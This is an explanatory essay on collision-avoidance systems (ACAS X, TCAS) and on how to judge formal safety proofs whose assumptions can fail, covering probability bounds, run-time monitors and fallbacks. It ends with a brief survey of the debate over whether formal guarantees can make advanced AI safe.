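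FlightGlobal reports evidence from the FAA's TCAS programme manager that ACAS Xr would have alerted the Army crew 73 seconds before the collision. In some runs it could not issue an alert, because below 200 ft the draft design monitors traffic without alerting. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger benefit if that limit drops to 100 ft.

The simulations assumed that pilots obeyed every advisory, with the usual delays of five and three seconds. The NTSB thinks this crew would probably have complied, because their airline trained them to respond promptly, but European records show that many crews do not comply. If a fraction $c$ of crews comply and the rest do nothing, a 90% reduction becomes $0.9c$, or 72% for $c = 0.8$ and 34% for $c = 0.38$. The 34% figure is only a rough guide, because some pilots whom the radar study classed as non-compliant responded late or weakly, and others manoeuvred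 the wrong way, which is worse than doing nothing.

Late responses are especially dangerous near the ground, where advisories also come late. In an invented example, a jet descending at 700 ft/min receives a climb advisory 15 seconds before it would hit an intruder in level flight. If the pilot responds after five seconds, accelerating upward at 0.25 g to a climb of 1,500 ft/min, the jet passes about 283 ft above the intruder. If the pilot responds after ten seconds, the separation is about 100 ft, the limit for an NMAC.

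Crews on this approach may well respond more slowly than the pilots in the standard model. The NTSB asked two crews to fly it in a simulator, with a traffic alert at roughly the same point as in the accident. The pilots in one crew rated their workload 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. The pilots in the other crew, who did not know the approach, both rated it 7, meaning the workload was not tolerable, and their captain abandoned the landing. Neither crew received a climb advisory, so the test does not measure the response assumed in the collision simulations.

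The simulation did not represent the size of the aircraft, so it measured risk by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions. Lincoln Laboratory estimates that a collision is generally about a tenth as likely as an NMAC. Treating a 90% reduction in NMACs as a 90% reduction in collisions assumes that the advisories do not change this ratio.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Choosing a lower altitude limit would also require data on ordinary low-altitude traffic, because the simulations covered one encounter and did not count unnecessary advisories on other approaches. Such advisories could have been frequent near Washington. Even if both aircraft followed the charts and the glide path, a helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 ft would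 have passed about 75 ft below a jet on approach to runway 33, which is less than the vertical NMAC threshold.

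## How to judge a guarantee when the model is incomplete

Flight records show that some of the assumptions behind collision avoidance proofs fail often. A proof with such an assumption can still be useful, depending on how often the assumption fails and what happens when it does. A reviewer can work this out in five steps:

1. Write down the assumption set: what the guarantee takes for granted about the intruder, the pilot, the sensors and the number of aircraft.
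2. Mark each assumption as a physical limit, a statistical claim or a convenience.
3. Estimate how often each assumption fails in the traffic where the system will fly.
4. Test what happens when it fails.
5. State what remains guaranteed.

### The five steps applied to one proof

A physical limit is a bound that no aircraft can exceed. A statistical claim holds in most encounters but not all, and needs data to support it. An assumption made for convenience keeps the calculation small, whether or not aircraft behave as it describes.

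The same assumption can belong to different classes depending on the number used. Cleaveland and colleagues justify their bound on the intruder's vertical acceleration by noting that every aircraft has a maximum. The bound is a physical limit if its value comes from the airframe. But with the usual values for the pilot's response, their most general theorem holds only if the bound is too low to allow an ordinary level-off, which makes it an assumption made for convenience.

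Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS shows how the steps work. The table uses the widest range of pilot responses for which their proof succeeded:

| Assumption | Kind | How often it fails | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder flies level | Convenience | Whenever an intruder climbs or descends | Unknown, because the analysis has no variable for the intruder's vertical rate |
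| Pilot responds to a first climb advisory at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² | Statistical claim | Often, since many recorded responses are weaker or in the opposite direction | The proof fails if the range is 1 ft/s² wider at each end |
| Pilot responds at once | Convenience | Almost always, since even the standard pilot model waits five seconds | With delays of up to three seconds, an NMAC becomes reachable unless the system blocks repeated reversals |
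| System knows the state exactly | Convenience | Always, to some degree | Unknown for this proof, but position errors of up to 5% defeated the companion proof for turns |
| Only one intruder | Statistical claim | Rarely, and never in the 1,084 European encounters with an advisory | Unknown |

None of the five is a physical limit. The network is still guaranteed to keep the aircraft at least 101 ft apart vertically while they are horizontally close, provided that there is a single level intruder, the state is known exactly, and the pilot responds at once within the stated range. Any claim about a climbing intruder or a slow pilot needs other evidence.

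Step 4 should also include combinations of failures, such as a response that is both late and weak.

### How often the assumptions must hold

Let $A$ be the event that every assumption holds throughout an encounter. An NMAC happens either when $A$ holds or when it does not, so

$$\Pr(\text{NMAC}) = \Pr(\text{NMAC and not } A) + \Pr(\text{NMAC and } A) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{not } A) + \Pr(\text{NMAC and } A).$$

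The inequality counts every encounter outside the assumption set as an NMAC. A perfect proof makes the last term zero, leaving the earlier bound $\delta = \Pr(\text{not } A)$.

The simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues indicate how small $\delta$ must be. The probability of an NMAC per encounter was 0.00311 without any system and 0.000172 with TCAS. If nothing is known about encounters outside the assumption set, a perfect proof therefore guarantees an improvement on having no system only if the assumptions hold in more than 99.69% of encounters. To guarantee an improvement on TCAS, they must hold in more than 99.98%, so they can fail in only about one encounter in 5,800.

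A system that misses these thresholds may still be at least as safe as TCAS, because the bound assumes the worst about every encounter outside the set, while the TCAS figure is an average over all simulated encounters.

The assumptions share one allowance, because $\delta$ can be as large as the sum of their failure probabilities. With five assumptions and the TCAS threshold, each may fail on average in only one encounter in 29,000. If an assumption can fail in any second, its failure probability adds up over the encounter, as in the $T\varepsilon$ bound, so even 1 in 100,000 per second is too much over 20 seconds.

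Showing that $\delta$ is small enough also takes data. By the earlier rule for samples without a failure, showing that $\delta$ is below the threshold for no system requires about 1,000 independent encounters without a violation, and showing that it is below the TCAS threshold requires about 17,500.

These encounters must be of the same kind as those used to produce the NMAC figures. TCAS issued an advisory in 51.1% of the simulated encounters of 2010 but in only about 0.1% of those in the European radar study, so the two studies counted very different events. The NMAC figures also depend on their own assumptions, including that the intruder is unequipped and that altitude is reported in 25 ft steps.

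### What a weak bound outside the set adds

Suppose an NMAC occurs in at most a fraction $q$ of the encounters in which an assumption fails. With a perfect proof inside the set, the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{NMAC}) \le q\,\delta.$$

Even a large value of $q$ relaxes the thresholds considerably:

| Bound on the NMAC probability when an assumption fails | Coverage needed to improve on no system | Coverage needed to improve on TCAS |
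|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing known) | 99.69% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 99.83% |
| 0.01 | 68.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.00311 (average risk without a system) | Any | 94.5% |

Simulation can support such a bound with relatively few runs if every run deliberately violates an assumption. Twenty-nine independent runs without an NMAC are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that $q$ is below 0.1, and 299 are enough for 0.01. The runs must reflect how the assumption fails in practice, so for pilot responses they need to include late, weak and opposite manoeuvres in realistic proportions.

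Suppose, for example, that the 2010 policy had a perfect proof that assumed crews follow its advisories. The policy alerted in 13.1% of encounters, and the European study classed only 38% of advisories as followed. If crews followed the same share of this policy's advisories, the assumption would fail in about 8% of encounters. That is 26 times the highest rate at which the proof alone could guarantee an improvement over having no system.

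Now suppose that crews who do not comply continue as before. In the simulations, about 2.2% of the encounters with an alert would have ended in an NMAC without the system. The bound becomes 0.081 × 0.022, or about 0.0018, which is 42% below the risk without a system. Opposite manoeuvres would raise the bound again, so measuring how dangerous they are may be more useful than extending the proof for crews who comply.

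The last row of the table assumes that encounters outside the assumption set are no more dangerous than average and that the system never makes them worse. Counting NMACs instead of encounters removes the need for the first assumption. If 30% of the NMACs that happen without a system fall outside the set, and the system does no harm there, the bound is 0.3 × 0.00311, or 0.00093. The second assumption needs separate evidence, because advisories can induce NMACs.

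### Checking the model during flight

All these figures are averages over encounters. A run-time monitor instead checks whether the assumptions hold in the current encounter. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents such monitors as a way to transfer a safety proof from the model to the real system.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor's conditions from the verified model itself, using a theorem prover. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most $m$ litres and now contains $x$. The controller sets a flow $f$ between −1 and 1 litre per second, and acts again within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The proof requires

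$$f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

because the tank then cannot overflow before the next decision. After $t$ seconds, the monitor checks that the controller chose a permitted flow, that $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and that the new level is $x + ft$, with some tolerance for effects that the model leaves out.

In an invented example, a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and the controller acts every four seconds, so it may add 0.5 litres per second. After two seconds at that rate the level should be 99 litres, but the sensor reads 99.4. The tank has not overflowed, so a check for overflow alone would find nothing wrong. But an unknown source is adding 0.2 litres per second, and the tank would overflow before the controller acts again. The monitor therefore triggers a fallback, which drains the tank at 1 litre per second.

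ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A model monitor compares two successive measurements and checks whether the model can explain the change.
- A controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect and replaces any command that the verified model does not permit.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the present command could lead to an unsafe state before the next check, if the real motion departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

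In collision avoidance, a controller monitor could test every advisory from a neural network against the safe region before the pilot receives it. If an advisory failed, the equipment would substitute one that passes. This would correct errors in the network, but not a wrong assumption about the intruder.

### Late detection

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that replacing a wrong command before it takes effect preserves safety. They have a similar theorem for motion that departs from the model, but it requires the fallback to begin when the departure starts. Sensors detect the departure only after the aircraft have moved, and the system cannot undo that movement.

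Sensor errors delay detection further. Suppose a proof allows the intruder to accelerate vertically at up to $c$ = 0.1 g, or 3.2 ft/s², and each measurement of its vertical rate may be wrong by up to $e$ = 3 ft/s. Over $t$ seconds, the monitor has to accept any measured change up to

$$ct + 2e = 3.2t + 6 \text{ ft/s}.$$

An intruder that levels off at 0.25 g changes its vertical rate by 8 ft/s in the first second, which is less than the 9.2 ft/s allowed. A monitor that compares only consecutive measurements, taken one second apart, may therefore never trigger. If it compares measurements further apart, it is certain to detect the manoeuvre after three seconds. By then, an intruder that was climbing at 1,800 ft/min has almost finished levelling off.

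In the earlier example, the level-off began ten seconds before closest approach. Detection takes three seconds and the pilot's response takes five, which leaves two seconds for the climb. A standard climb gains about 16 ft in that time. A smaller tolerance would detect the manoeuvre sooner but would also trigger on sensor noise.

The ordinary policy keeps updating its advice without waiting for the monitor, which signals when the proof no longer applies. A prediction monitor can act before the intruder manoeuvres, but it has to assume that any intruder might manoeuvre, so the system intervenes earlier in encounters that would have ended safely.

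### A guarantee for the fallback

In the tank example, draining at 1 litre per second works only if the unknown inflow is smaller than that. Mitsch and Platzer likewise guarantee a safe fallback only if the departure from the model has a known bound. Without a known bound, the fallback may still be the best available action, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

In the flight example in their 2018 paper, both aircraft fly at constant speed. The intruder flies straight, while own aircraft either flies straight or enters a circular holding pattern. The proof that the circle is safe depends on the intruder flying straight, so it no longer applies if the monitor triggers because the intruder has begun to turn.

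A fallback therefore needs a proof for a wider assumption set than the one whose failure triggers it. Let $N$ be the narrow set for normal operation and $W$ the wide set for the fallback. If both proofs are perfect, then

$$\Pr(\text{NMAC}) \le \Pr(\text{outside } W) + \Pr(\text{inside } W \text{ but outside } N, \text{ and the fallback starts too late}).$$

Suppose 5% of encounters fall outside $N$ and 0.1% fall outside $W$, and the fallback starts too late in 2% of those outside $N$ but inside $W$. The bound is then 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.02, or about 0.002. This is better than no system but more than ten times the TCAS figure. About half of it comes from late detection.

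Frequent fallbacks also have drawbacks. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a fallback controller that extends the earlier collision avoidance proofs and takes over when a collision is imminent. They warn that the fallback and main controllers can interfere with each other and keep the vehicle from reaching its goal. This concern led them to look for ways to prove the safety of a neural network controller directly. On an airliner, a monitor that triggers at every routine level-off would produce the unnecessary advisories that ACAS X was designed to reduce.

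A monitor can also provide data for step 3 of the procedure, because each violation it records is a case where the model did not fit. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising a model that fails often. The monitor records only what the sensors can measure, so it cannot detect an intruder pilot's intention to level off until the aircraft begins to do so.

### The same dispute about advanced AI

AI researchers disagree about whether guarantees of this kind can cover advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves or bounds compliance. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, allow for more than can really happen.

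In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build such a model for the most serious threats. He notes that engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but that their proof did not cover the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the necessary models of biology are far beyond current science.

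*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a proponent, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that the model need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The reply adds that a run-time monitor and a backup controller would provide further protection. One commenter thinks that useful models of this kind are infeasible, and that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

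The objection to monitoring is weak, because a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions is a good reason to check them. The doubt about feasibility is more serious. Aircraft obey known laws of motion, yet proofs with a simple bound on acceleration either exclude a routine level-off or include manoeuvres no airliner could sustain. Another commenter asks how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, which has no known limit as clear as an aircraft's maximum acceleration.

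Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson also criticises, defends a narrower aim in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He wants engineers to design software, cryptography and hardware whose safety can be proved. Another participant objects that such a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that it is harmless to every other system it might affect.
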